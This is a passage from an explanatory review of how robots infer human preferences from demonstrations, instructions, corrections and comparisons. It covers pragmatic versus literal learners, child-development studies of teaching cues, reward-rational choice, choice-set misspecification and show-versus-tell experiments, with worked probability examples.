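Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, while model 2 gets the coffee drinkers the wrong way round. To score the predictions, multiply the probabilities that a model gives to all nine actions:

Model 1: (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ = 0.0033

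Model 2: (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008

Model 1 makes the observed behaviour four times as probable. To score the inferences, multiply the probabilities that the robot gives to what each person really wanted, starting from even odds. Under both models, anyone at the kettle certainly wants tea and anyone at the machine certainly wants coffee, so only the three people at the fridge matter. Model 1 gives tea and coffee 1/2 each. Model 2 gives tea 1/3 and coffee 2/3, and two of the three people at the fridge want coffee:

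Model 1: (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

Model 2: (1/3) · (2/3)² = 4/27 = 0.148

So the worse predictor infers better. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which must be a slip. It would give 8/81, or 0.099, and the example would no longer prove their point.)

Model 2 scores higher only because the robot starts from even odds. If the robot started with the correct prior, that two-thirds of people want coffee, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2's score would drop to 16/125 (0.128).

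An incorrect prior can't explain the problem in the tile experiment. Every walker faced each of the eight reward functions once, so the robots' uniform prior was correct. With a correct prior and a perfect model of people, a robot would do at least as well on average as any other. The problem must therefore come from the models' mistakes about people.

Engineers could avoid the problem by choosing the model of the human that leads the robot to the best inferences. Milli and Dragan point out that this is much harder to compute, because the robot's belief in one reward function depends on the probabilities that the model assigns to the demonstration under all the others.

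Hong and colleagues ran experiments with several human biases in different environments, and also analysed real human behaviour. Across these tests, the error in the learned reward function fell as the model of the human came closer to what people did. The experiments were about biased people, not teachers, but they suggest that cases like Milli and Dragan's counterexample, where a better predictor of human behaviour is worse at inferring the reward, are possible but not usual.

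### The same walks with a different score

Simulated observers judged the same walks in the 2020 paper by Ho and colleagues, and pragmatic interpretation did help them slightly, as it did human observers.

The two teams scored their observers differently. Ho and colleagues used the probability that an observer gave to the right answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan checked only whether the observer's most probable combination of all three colours was correct. An observer that guesses each colour correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all three right only 73% of the time.

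A more important difference is that average probability rewards confidence. Suppose two observers judge a single colour on ten walks. The cautious one gives the truth a probability of 0.6 on nine walks and 0.4 on the tenth. The confident one gives it 0.95 on eight walks and 0.05 on the other two. Their scores are:

| | Best guess correct | Average probability of the truth | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
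| Cautious observer | 90% | 0.58 | −0.55 |
| Confident observer | 80% | 0.77 | −0.64 |

The confident observer is wrong twice as often but still has the higher average probability. The cautious observer also does better on the log score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Pragmatic interpretation mostly makes an observer surer of conclusions that a literal observer would also reach, so Ho and colleagues' measure is likely to favour it.

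The measures could therefore account for the whole disagreement, but the models changed as well. In the 2020 simulations, people take a completely random action 5% of the time. Allowing for this can keep a single strange step from misleading an observer. Suppose that without the allowance, a step has a probability of one in a million under the true reward function and one in a thousand under a false one. The step would shift the odds by 1,000 to 1 in favour of the false one. If 5% of actions are random and there are four directions, every step has a probability of at least 0.0125, and the same step shifts the odds by only 1.08 to 1. The models in Milli and Dragan's experiment did not allow for completely random actions. Scoring both teams' observers on both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the models.

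### Later tests

Pragmatic learners have done better in later tests on human data, though those tests used words and comparisons instead of walks. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), simulated learners used instructions and descriptions that people had written. The literal learner carried out any instruction it could, which helped at first because the instructions guided its exploration. But 57% of the instructions named an action that was not the best one available, and the literal learner ended up behind the pragmatic one because it kept obeying them. This literal learner is a weaker baseline than Milli and Dragan's literal robot, which allows for mistakes and treats each action as evidence to be weighed.

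*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on real users' descriptions and preference labels. The pragmatic method outperformed the alternatives, especially when the reward was sparse. The paper's simulations gave the same result, whereas Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot did well only in simulation. How people use words to inform a learner may be easier to predict than how they walk across a grid, because words have fixed meanings that both sides know.

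The most direct reply to Milli and Dragan, by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, has no human data. Their argument that pragmatic robots give people more control rests on proofs and a simulated block-building game. They also leave out actions that make little sense under any goal, such as putting a block far from the others, and say that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that pragmatic robots do badly when people behave in some unexpected way, so a robot that stops when its model fits badly might avoid some of the errors. The robots in the tile experiment couldn't stop, because they had to name a reward function after every walk.

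Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human instead, by building robots that are easier to teach. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) take this approach in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. Their teacher shows the learner two ways of doing a task and says which is better. The learner takes each comparison at face value and rules out reward functions that are inconsistent with it, or lowers their probability. A learner that picked the pairs itself could expect to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities each time, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that eliminates three-quarters of them. In simulation, a teacher who always knew what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds.

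Real teachers lose track of what the learner knows, especially when they share the work. In Mirenzi and Admoni's example, one family member teaches a robot on Monday where the cutlery goes, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. When the first comes back, she wastes time teaching it about the mug. Mirenzi and Admoni's learner therefore tells the teacher something about what it has learned, either by summarising its current belief or by working out what the teacher probably thinks it knows and correcting the teacher's largest error.

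Mirenzi and Admoni tested both kinds of message on 101 people, who took turns with a simulated co-teacher. The learner's final estimate was closest to the true reward function when its messages corrected the teacher's errors. But when they counted only the improvement from the participants' own turns, these corrections did better than no messages but no better than the simple summary.

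## Recognising when an action is meant to inform

Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot was designed to assume from the start that every walker was teaching it. People usually assume this only after some sign that the other person wants to tell them something, such as a look, a word or a pause.

### Making the intention plain

Suppose a man and a woman share a flat, and he could learn in any of three ways that the milk has run out. He may happen to see her pour the last of it into her tea, in which case she informs him by accident. She may leave the empty carton on the worktop, hoping that he will notice it and buy more but wanting him to think she just forgot to throw it away. She then acts to inform him but hides her purpose. Or she may catch his eye and shake the empty carton upside down, wanting him both to learn that the milk has run out and to see that she is telling him so.

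Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson call this open display ostension in relevance theory, the account of communication they published in 1986. They separate the informative intention, to get someone to believe something, from the communicative intention, to get that person to recognise the informative intention. Grice made a similar distinction between the driver who flashes her headlights and Herod, who simply let Salome see John the Baptist's head.

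Ostension, or openly asking for attention, changes what an observer can infer. According to relevance theory, a person who does this implies that her message is worth the effort of working out, and that she has made it as easy to understand as her abilities and preferences allow. So if she shakes an empty milk carton at her housemate, he looks for a reason why it should matter to him, and may conclude that it's his turn to buy milk. He would have no reason to do this if he just saw her pouring tea. Critics object that nobody can measure relevance in this sense, so the theory doesn't determine how much he should conclude.

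Ho and colleagues' model of showing gives exact numbers but leaves out ostension. Its demonstrator plans for an observer who thinks she is only doing the task, and no part of her plan is meant to reveal that she is teaching. In this she is like the woman who leaves the carton on the worktop. Ho and colleagues suggest extending the model to a demonstrator who also wants the observer to notice her intention. Her plan would then begin with a glance or a "watch this".

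### The same event with different introductions

Butler and Markman (2010), in *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, tested whether children use these signals. They showed three- and four-year-olds a small block, called a "blicket", with a magnet hidden at one end. While tidying up, the experimenter either said "Look, watch this!" and placed the block on some paperclips, or seemed to drop it there and said "Oops!" Paperclips stuck to it in both cases. The experimenter then put out ten more blickets, none of them magnetic, and left the child to play for a minute.

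Four-year-olds tried to pick up paperclips with the new blocks an average of 9.3 times after the demonstration and 2.9 times after the accident. Half of the 16 three-year-olds who saw the demonstration tried the new blocks, but none of the 16 who saw the accident did. The difference remained in a second experiment, in which the experimenter said "Wow!" in both conditions in case "Oops!" had made the magnetism seem bad.

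Butler and Markman acknowledged that an experimenter who says "Look, watch this!" is acting both deliberately and for the child's benefit, and that either could explain the result. In 2012 they therefore added a condition in which he deliberately placed the block on the paperclips but ignored the child. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, four-year-olds explored more only when he had addressed them, and his silent, deliberate action had no more detectable effect than the accident. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

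Younger children can make the distinction if the object has a name. Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, ran the same three conditions with 192 children. Half of them heard the experimenter call the objects "doffels". The average number of attempts with the non-magnetic objects was:

| | "Look!" | Deliberate, child ignored | "Oops!" |
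|---|---|---|---|
| Age two, object named | 8.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Age two, no name | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Age three, object named | 9.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Age three, no name | 8.4 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

When the object had a name, children of both ages made significantly more attempts after "Look!" than after the silent, deliberate action. Without a name, the difference was not significant. Two-year-olds may need the name to realise that the objects are all of one kind. For three-year-olds, the name made little difference after "Look!", but those who heard the name made fewer attempts after the silent action. Butler and Tomasello suggest that these children expected the adult to point out anything important about doffels, so they took her silence to mean that the magnetism was unimportant. If so, an observer can also learn from the absence of ostension.

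*Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) notes that, even without a teaching signal, children in some contexts take almost any confident, deliberate action on a new object as the proper way to use it. A signal may then make them rely on this conclusion more strongly. Children also have to work out which actions the signal covers. *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference* (Butler, 2012) reports experiments with 312 preschoolers. In some of these experiments, children picked out the actions within a longer interaction that the adult meant as demonstrations. A robot would need the same ability, because a cue like "watch this" doesn't show where the lesson ends.

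### Infants, a lamp and a banana

Infants seem to respond to ostension before they can talk. In a 2002 experiment, an adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, compared with 21% if her hands had been occupied. All the infants also used their hands, so they knew an easier way to switch on the lamp.

The original explanation was that infants expect people to act efficiently. If the adult's hands are full, that explains why she touched the lamp with her head. If they are free, she must have some other reason, and the infant copies her to find out what it is. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), two of whom had helped propose this explanation, reject it in *Beyond rational imitation* because it treats both copying and not copying as evidence that infants assume efficiency. They argue that infants copy the head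 touch because the adult has openly presented it to them as something to learn. The lesson includes using the head when her hands are free, but when they are full it is only that touching the lamp turns it on.

To test this, they repeated the experiment with 14-month-olds and varied whether the adult engaged with the infant. In one version she looked at the infant and called the infant's name before touching the lamp. In the other she ignored the infant and touched the lamp only after a colleague signalled that the infant was paying attention. Infants copied the head touch more often when her hands were free than when they were full, but only if she had engaged with them first.

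Ho and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern. A literal observer who sees someone with free hands use her head mostly attributes it to a lapse. A pragmatic observer finds it more likely that she wants him to know that the head is the right thing to use. But the model was fitted to results that were already known, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

Other researchers doubt that infants reason about the adult's hands. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* found the usual difference: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were full. But when infants first had a chance to get used to the adult with her hands full, 11 of 15 copied her, which suggests that the unusual sight had distracted the others. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found that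 infants copied from memory, but found no evidence of rational inference. These results count more against the efficiency explanation than against an effect of ostension. Still, eye contact may change what infants notice, even when they are paying attention in both conditions.

Hernik and Csibra (2015) found evidence of another effect of ostension by measuring how long infants looked at events, rather than whether they copied them. In *Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations*, 13.5-month-olds watched films of two upturned flower pots. Whenever a hand covered an unpeeled banana with one pot, the banana came out peeled. The other pot turned a peeled banana into an unpeeled one. A friendly voice said "I will show you something" in the tone adults use with babies. Later, in silent films that began with the banana already covered, infants looked longer when a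 pot produced the wrong kind of banana, which suggests that they had learned what each pot was for.

Infants who had not heard the speech directed at them were surprised by the first wrong bananas but soon stopped looking longer at them. Infants who had heard it kept looking longer, as if a few exceptions couldn't change what the pot was for. A further experiment gave similar results. When the pots had left the bananas unchanged in the earlier films, infants showed no detectable difference, even with the friendly voice.

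Children in the magnet experiments were similarly slow to give up the belief that blickets in general are magnetic, even though each failed attempt with a non-magnetic block was evidence against it. This persistence is useful when the teacher is right and a single failure is a fluke. But it would also make a robot slower to correct itself if it had mistaken an ordinary action for a lesson.

### Inferring the reward and the intent together

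A robot that can't be sure whether someone is teaching can treat her intent as another unknown. Write I for the intent, which is either doing or showing. After a demonstration d, the robot's belief is

P(R, I | d) ∝ P(d | R, I) · P(R, I)

The likelihood comes from the model of doing or the model of showing, depending on the intent I. The robot finds the probability of a reward function by summing its joint probability with each intent.

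Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose someone who is showing a task makes a certain odd detour 20% of the time, and someone who is only doing it makes the detour 1% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the detour, the probability that she is showing rises to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 0.95

If she doesn't make the detour, the probability falls only to 45%, because most people who are showing don't make it either.

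The 95% figure depends on the starting odds. In a home, people may be teaching the robot only 5% of the time, and the same detour then raises the probability that they are teaching to 51%. The figure also depends on which explanations the robot considers. Suppose that 45% of people are showing, 45% are doing, and 10% are distracted and make the detour as often as people who are showing. The probability of showing after a detour is then 79%, but a robot that doesn't consider distraction would still calculate 95%.

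An observer's belief about a person's intent affects what he learns about the reward from her actions. In the earlier example, an observer who saw her walk round the orange tile was 64% sure that orange was dangerous if he thought she was just doing the task, and 85% sure if he thought she was demonstrating it. If he considered the two equally likely, he should be 73% sure. If an unrelated detour had already made him 95% sure that she was demonstrating, he should be 83% sure.

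Ho and colleagues tested an observer of this kind, which they call an uncertain pragmatic observer, on people's walks from both their experiments. On the coloured tiles, it assigned showing a probability about 9 percentage points higher, on average, for people who were showing than for people only doing the task. On the jumper tiles, where people could take risky jumps to make a point, the difference was 17 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but an average gap of 9 points is too small for a robot to rely on when it judges a single walk. Some of the difficulty must come from the walks themselves, since Milli and Dragan found that 30% of the showing group moved more like people only doing the task.

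The observer was better at learning about the task. On the coloured tiles, it gave the correct reward function a probability about 23 percentage points higher when the walker was showing. So it could benefit from teaching without being sure that it was being taught. But this doesn't show that modelling intent improved its accuracy, because literal observers also learned more from the showing group, and Milli and Dragan's mixture of the two models did not help their robot.

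The walks contained no looks or words, so the observer had to infer from the same few steps both that the person was teaching and what she was teaching. Ostension provides separate evidence that someone is teaching. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the people who are showing say "watch this" first, and only 1% of other people do. In the home where people teach 5% of the time, the words alone raise the probability of showing to 72%. If the detour follows, and the two signals are independent given her intent, the probability reaches 98%. Engineers may therefore gain more from detecting "watch this" than from modelling detours in more detail.

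### Does she know, and does the learner know that?

A robot can correctly recognise a lesson and still learn something false from it. Shafto and colleagues give the example of looking for the best coffee in Paris. You see your neighbour Véronique buy a cup in one café, perhaps only because she is in a hurry. In another, your neighbour Madeleine sees you and nods at her coffee. The nod is good evidence that she recommends the coffee, but she could have terrible taste.

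People usually know what they want better than a robot does, but their actions also depend on what they believe about the world. Someone who wrongly thinks orange tiles are safe may cross one to teach an observer that they are, and so mislead him. A pragmatic observer who trusts her completely becomes 91% sure that orange is safe. If there is a one in five chance that she has the colours the wrong way round, he should be only 75% sure.

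Psychologists who study trust in informants ask how learners judge whether someone is knowledgeable and helpful. In Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues' *Not by number alone*, 1,024 adults read cartoons about a man who discovered some or all of a gadget's four functions and then taught some of them to a woman. They rated his ability as a teacher. The gadget could tell the time, report the weather, say hello or beep, and a separate group had rated the first two functions as more useful.

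The researchers' model assumes that a better teacher is more likely to choose demonstrations that are useful to the learner, although each demonstration costs him some effort. An observer who knows what the teacher knew can therefore work back from what he taught to how good he is:

P(quality | what he knew, what he taught) ∝ P(what he taught | what he knew, quality) · P(quality)

People's ratings followed this logic. They rated a man who taught two functions higher if he knew only those two than if he knew all four. Which two he taught affected his rating only if he had left others out. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the story, though the researchers had set two of its parameters to fit those averages.

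People didn't fully allow for the man's ignorance until something prompted them to. Between the first and last ratings, they answered questions about what he knew and how good his intentions were. Those who had read about a man who knew only one function and taught it gave a last rating that was, on average, 0.77 points higher than their first on a seven-point scale.

A robot could use the same reasoning to decide how much to infer from what someone leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful teacher demonstrating a machine leaves out a useful setting 10% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. If the robot starts 80% sure that its owner is careful and then discovers that she left out a useful setting, it should become only 44% sure. The next time she shows it a machine that is equally likely to have a second setting or not, and demonstrates only one, it should be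 76% sure that there isn't another, compared with 85% before it discovered the omission. But the omission is no sign of carelessness if she didn't know about the setting.

A good teacher also has to know what the learner already believes. She might skip the second setting because she thinks someone else has taught it to the robot. If the robot assumes she knows what it believes, it may conclude that the setting doesn't exist. Mirenzi and Admoni's learner reduces this risk by telling her what it has learned.

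### Guests, cameras and liars

People also communicate for reasons other than teaching. Ho and colleagues mention giving roses on Valentine's Day to convey feelings, asking a very technical question at a talk to seem clever, and driving a Maserati to display wealth. They note that what people want to convey varies with the setting and the relationship. A learner that expects every open display to be a lesson about the task will be wrong about most of these cases.

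Politeness is a harder case, because a polite person may want others to believe something false about her preferences. Imagine a guest who takes a second helping of stew while her host is watching. Suppose that at home, people who like a stew take more 60% of the time and people who dislike it 5% of the time. For guests, the figures are 80% and 50%. A robot that starts with even odds should be 92% sure that she likes the stew if she is at home, but only 62% sure if she is a guest. If the robot sees her smiling at the host, it can correctly conclude that she wants to communicate, but it would be wrong to take her message as the truth about what she wants to eat and serve her the stew every week.

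People may also be observed against their will. An employee whose employer has put a camera above her desk may avoid phoning her doctor or reading about other jobs while it is on. The camera then records no calls to the doctor, whether or not her health matters to her. A learner that treats her as a teacher will conclude that it doesn't, because a teacher would have shown it. A literal learner can make the same mistake if it assumes that she behaves as she would in private. In fact, the missing calls are not evidence either way. She might also work more slowly or more busily than usual because she is being watched, and those actions would be better evidence of what she wants her employer to think than of how she likes to work.

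Ostension can make matters worse when someone misleads the learner on purpose, because a liar can also say "watch this". Suppose a walker wants the observer to get the orange tile wrong, and is as skilled at misleading as the helpful demonstrator is at teaching. She crosses the tile 83% of the time if it is dangerous and 8% if it is safe. If one walker in five misleads and the rest are helpful, an observer who sees someone cross should be 75% sure that orange is safe, the same as when one in five was mistaken. If half the walkers mislead, he should stay at 50%.

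Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a liar can adapt to the learner. If the learner came to believe the opposite of whatever the liar showed him, she could start showing him the truth. Shafto and colleagues note that a 1967 proof that learners cannot master certain broad classes of language from example sentences assumes that an adversary chooses the sentences. The problem is considerably easier when the sentences are drawn at random. A learner who suspects deception may therefore do better with examples that the suspected liar didn't choose, such as tiles picked at random and tested for a penalty.

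## Instructions, corrections and comparisons as informative choices

People also reveal what they want when they tell a robot what to do, push its arm aside, say which of two results they prefer, or switch it off. A robot can interpret a push in the same way as a walk across coloured tiles, by comparing it with the other things the person could have done.

### One formula for many signals

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats each of these signals as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. A reward function gives values to the things a robot might do, not to sentences or pushes. The method therefore also needs a grounding, which is a rule that says what robot behaviour each option stands for. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, then

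P(c | R, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all the options in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, as in IRL.

| Signal | Options the person chose from | Behaviour an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours she saw | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have demonstrated | That demonstration |
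| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, at random |
| Praise or punishment | Praising or punishing | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
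| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Whatever people could have done to leave it like that |

Suppose that carrying on is equally likely to be worth 2 points more or 2 points less to her than stopping. At β = 1, she switches the robot off 88% of the time if carrying on is worse and 12% of the time if it is better. If she switches it off, the robot should therefore assign a probability of 88% to carrying on being worse for her.

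The options and groundings aren't always obvious. Experiments have found that people praise or punish a robot by comparing its behaviour with what they expected. A punishment therefore means that the person would have preferred the expected behaviour, which the robot has to guess. The last row of the table applies even when the person is absent. If a carpet lies on the shortest way across a room and nobody has trodden on it, people have probably been walking round it on purpose.

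If several signals are independent once the reward function is fixed, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of signal to ask for next. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### Where the formula is literal

The person in this formula chooses an option based on the behaviour it stands for, without considering what the robot will infer about her reward function. When the options are demonstrations, she is therefore the literal human of ordinary IRL.

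An instruction has a literal meaning, but what a robot should infer from it also depends on what else the speaker could have said. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay put would probably have said so. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to want the robot to walk round a lake or to stay where it is, and the robot earns 2 points for doing what she wants and 0 otherwise. "Do not go into the water" allows both behaviours, so its average reward is 1. "Stay there" earns 0 if she wants the robot to walk and 2 if she wants it to stay. If these are her only instructions and β = 1, she says "Do not go into the water" 73% of the time when she wants the robot to walk and 27% of the time when she wants it to stay. A robot that hears it should therefore be 73% sure that she wants it to walk. If she could also have said "Walk round the lake", she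 would be equally likely to say "Do not go into the water" in either case, and the robot should still consider both wishes equally likely.

The paper describes this as equivalent to the RSA model, although its speaker maximises average reward rather than the logarithm of the listener's belief, as the standard RSA speaker does. In both cases, the speaker chooses her words for a robot that takes them literally. But the paper's speaker considers only what the robot will do now, not what it will learn about her preferences for next time. To make the robot pragmatic about her preferences too, engineers would have to replace R(ψ(c)) with the value of what the robot will do after updating its belief, as in CIRL, or with how strongly it will believe in the true reward function, as in the formula for showing.

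This replacement matters most when she has some choice in what to send. Mirenzi and Admoni's teachers, for example, picked the two behaviours to compare instead of answering about a pair the robot picked.

The kind of signal she uses can also be informative. Suppose a robot is delivering a tray by a route she dislikes, and she is equally likely to want it delivered another way or not delivered at all. In both cases, stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −2. If she can only switch the robot off, doing so doesn't indicate which she wants. Now suppose she can also push it onto another route, which is worth 2 if she wants the tray delivered and −2 if she doesn't. At β = 1, she would use the off switch 12% of the time if she wants the tray delivered and 79% of the time if she doesn't. If she switches the robot off, it should now be 87% sure that she doesn't want the tray delivered.

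*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* calls this a meta-choice and models her as picking a kind of signal, then a particular signal of that kind. In a simulated grid with lava, a robot that took the meta-choice into account learned more from the same signals. But when the simulated person picked the kind of signal at random, a robot that assumed she had picked it carefully ended up with badly wrong beliefs and much higher regret. When she chose with moderate care, misjudging how much care she took did little harm. The paper concludes that a robot should stop assuming people choose the kind of signal carefully if they turn out to be bad at it. This resembles Milli and Dragan's argument for the literal robot.

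### Options she didn't have

The robot with the tray should be 87% sure only if she could have pushed it. If she was too far away to reach it, the robot should be 50% sure.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with a dull design and more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

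To see how much such mistakes matter, they simulated people who gave demonstrations on four grids with lava. Each person gave the best demonstration on her own list of options, while the robot assumed a different list. Regret here is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew her real list. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The results depended on how the lists differed and on whether the best option on either list was available to her:

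| Best option | Robot's list, compared with hers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Lacks some of her options and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Lacks some of her options and adds others | 2.06 |

The typical mistake was harmless, since the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points.

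The figures in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. If she would make the same choice from either list, and each list is as likely to be hers as the robot's, the average regret is zero. For every pair of lists where the mistake hurts, swapping them gives a pair where it helps by the same amount. Since she would behave the same way with either list, there is no reason to expect the robot to do better by assuming her real one.

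The robot gets a person's preferences badly wrong when her choice is the worst of the options it assumes she had. In one simulation, the person had two routes, both long and crossing a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she had chosen it over several shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that she liked long walks and lava, when she disliked both.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end point to people. The robot treated the goal as another feature of the grid, and it assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long route through lava because it was the best of those she had considered. The robot inferred that she had rejected the safer route,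 and its regret was 0.67.

They suggest that engineers should lean towards long lists of options, because these made the last row less likely and did slightly better than the correct list in the second row. That gain of 0.04 is too small to rely on, since it comes from 24 trials with a standard deviation of 0.49. A long list also doesn't prevent the peanut mistake. The robot's list there was too long, and the shopper's choice was the worst on it because she had noticed only one pack. Their other suggestion, to have the robot check with the person what her options were, would help in this case. If she does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

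A wrong list of the options a person considered misleads a pragmatic robot more than a literal one. In the example of the orange tile, suppose the walker took the detour because she hadn't noticed the direct route. Her walk is then no evidence about orange, and an observer should stay at 50%. But the literal observer becomes 64% sure that orange is dangerous, and the pragmatic one 85%.

### Corrections the robot can't represent

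A robot can have a complete list of a person's options and still have no way to represent what she wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to someone's body, so she pushes the arm away. The robot's reward function has a weight for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

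Keeping a probability for every possible reward function doesn't help, because all of them leave out what she cares about. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot ask whether any of them explains the push. If she had wanted the cup nearer the table, she would have pushed straight down, which takes less effort than pushing sideways. The robot therefore compares her push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the height by the same amount:

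estimated β = k / (2 · (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a downward push of strength 1 would have been enough. If she pushed with strength 1.1, the estimate is 7 / (2 × 0.21), or about 17, and she was probably correcting the height. If she pushed with strength 3, mostly sideways, the estimate is 7 / (2 × 8), or about 0.44, and she was probably correcting something else. The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the correction was relevant, and learns less when the probability is low and nothing when it is zero.

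Bobu and colleagues set up this conversion with data from 12 people who each corrected a real robot arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot could represent what the person was correcting. Even irrelevant pushes changed the features it could represent, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that people did not intend to teach it.

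Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. When they corrected something the arm couldn't represent, regret was significantly lower with the new method than with one that treated every push as reliable. There was no detectable difference when the arm could represent what they were correcting. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

This robot reasons like a pragmatic listener, but the reasoning makes it more cautious instead of more confident. It doesn't learn that she wants the cup further from her body, only that it shouldn't revise what it has inferred about the table. The method also assumes that people don't waste effort, so if she exaggerated a push to make her meaning clear, the robot might treat it as irrelevant. Bobu and colleagues' method is therefore safest with people who are correcting the robot's path rather than trying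 to teach it.

### Showing against telling

A person could avoid some of these misunderstandings by saying "Keep the cup away from me". But understanding those words also depends on what both sides can perceive and represent.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested this with 164 pairs of people. A learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw coloured shapes but not their values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who knew the values either replayed the round as a demonstration or sent chat messages. Half of the conditions also let the teacher see the shapes and colours. The learners' average total scores were:

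| | Teacher sees shapes, colours and values | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours barely helped. These teachers couldn't write "pink circles are best", so they wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was no use in the next round. Demonstrators didn't need to know what the learner saw, because they could just collect the valuable objects.

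The average scores don't show that people learned different things. Learners who saw demonstrations tended to work out that circles were good, but only those whose teachers could describe the shapes and colours correctly gave pink circles extra weight. Picking up a pink circle doesn't show whether its colour, its shape or the combination matters.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied how complicated the rule was. In the first experiment, which 208 pairs finished, each object was good or bad according to its colour, its shape and whether it was solid or hollow. The simplest rules used one feature, such as "blue is good", and the hardest combined several. Afterwards, learners said which of the eight kinds of object were good. In the researchers' regression, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules,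 and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. A second experiment with 284 pairs again hid the features from some teachers, which made teaching with language less effective, but not teaching by demonstration.

Most of the demonstrators did not adapt their play to teach, so a pragmatic robot that assumed they did would usually have been wrong. In the second experiment, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so they looked the same as the play of someone who only wanted points. Points from a demonstration didn't count in the 2020 game, so teachers could have picked up a single object to show its value, but the researchers found no clear strategy of this kind. Perhaps eight seconds was too short for that, or perhaps collecting several good objects seemed informative enough. The walkers in the tile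 experiment, by contrast, looped and backtracked to communicate.

With rules of medium difficulty, teachers who demonstrated found the task easy while their learners found it hard, but teachers and learners who used language agreed on how difficult it was. Demonstration therefore suits a person who has little time and a learner that can do a lot of inference, as many robots can. The 2020 paper suggests starting with demonstrations to convey the general idea, then using words to correct the details.

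### What her words reveal about her preferences

People often give instructions that also hint at their reasons. Someone who books a flight can pick out the same one as "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". A system that just books it learns only that she chose an expensive JetBlue flight. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that also learns from how she described it. Their speaker has two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe what she wants in general:

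P(words | R) = α · P_action(words | R) + (1 − α) · P_reward(words | R)

P_action is the probability that the speaker would use these words if she only wanted the listener to pick the best flight on the list. P_reward is the probability that she would use them if she were describing her preferences, and α sets the balance between the two. The listener uses this model of the speaker and Bayes' rule to infer her preferences from her words.

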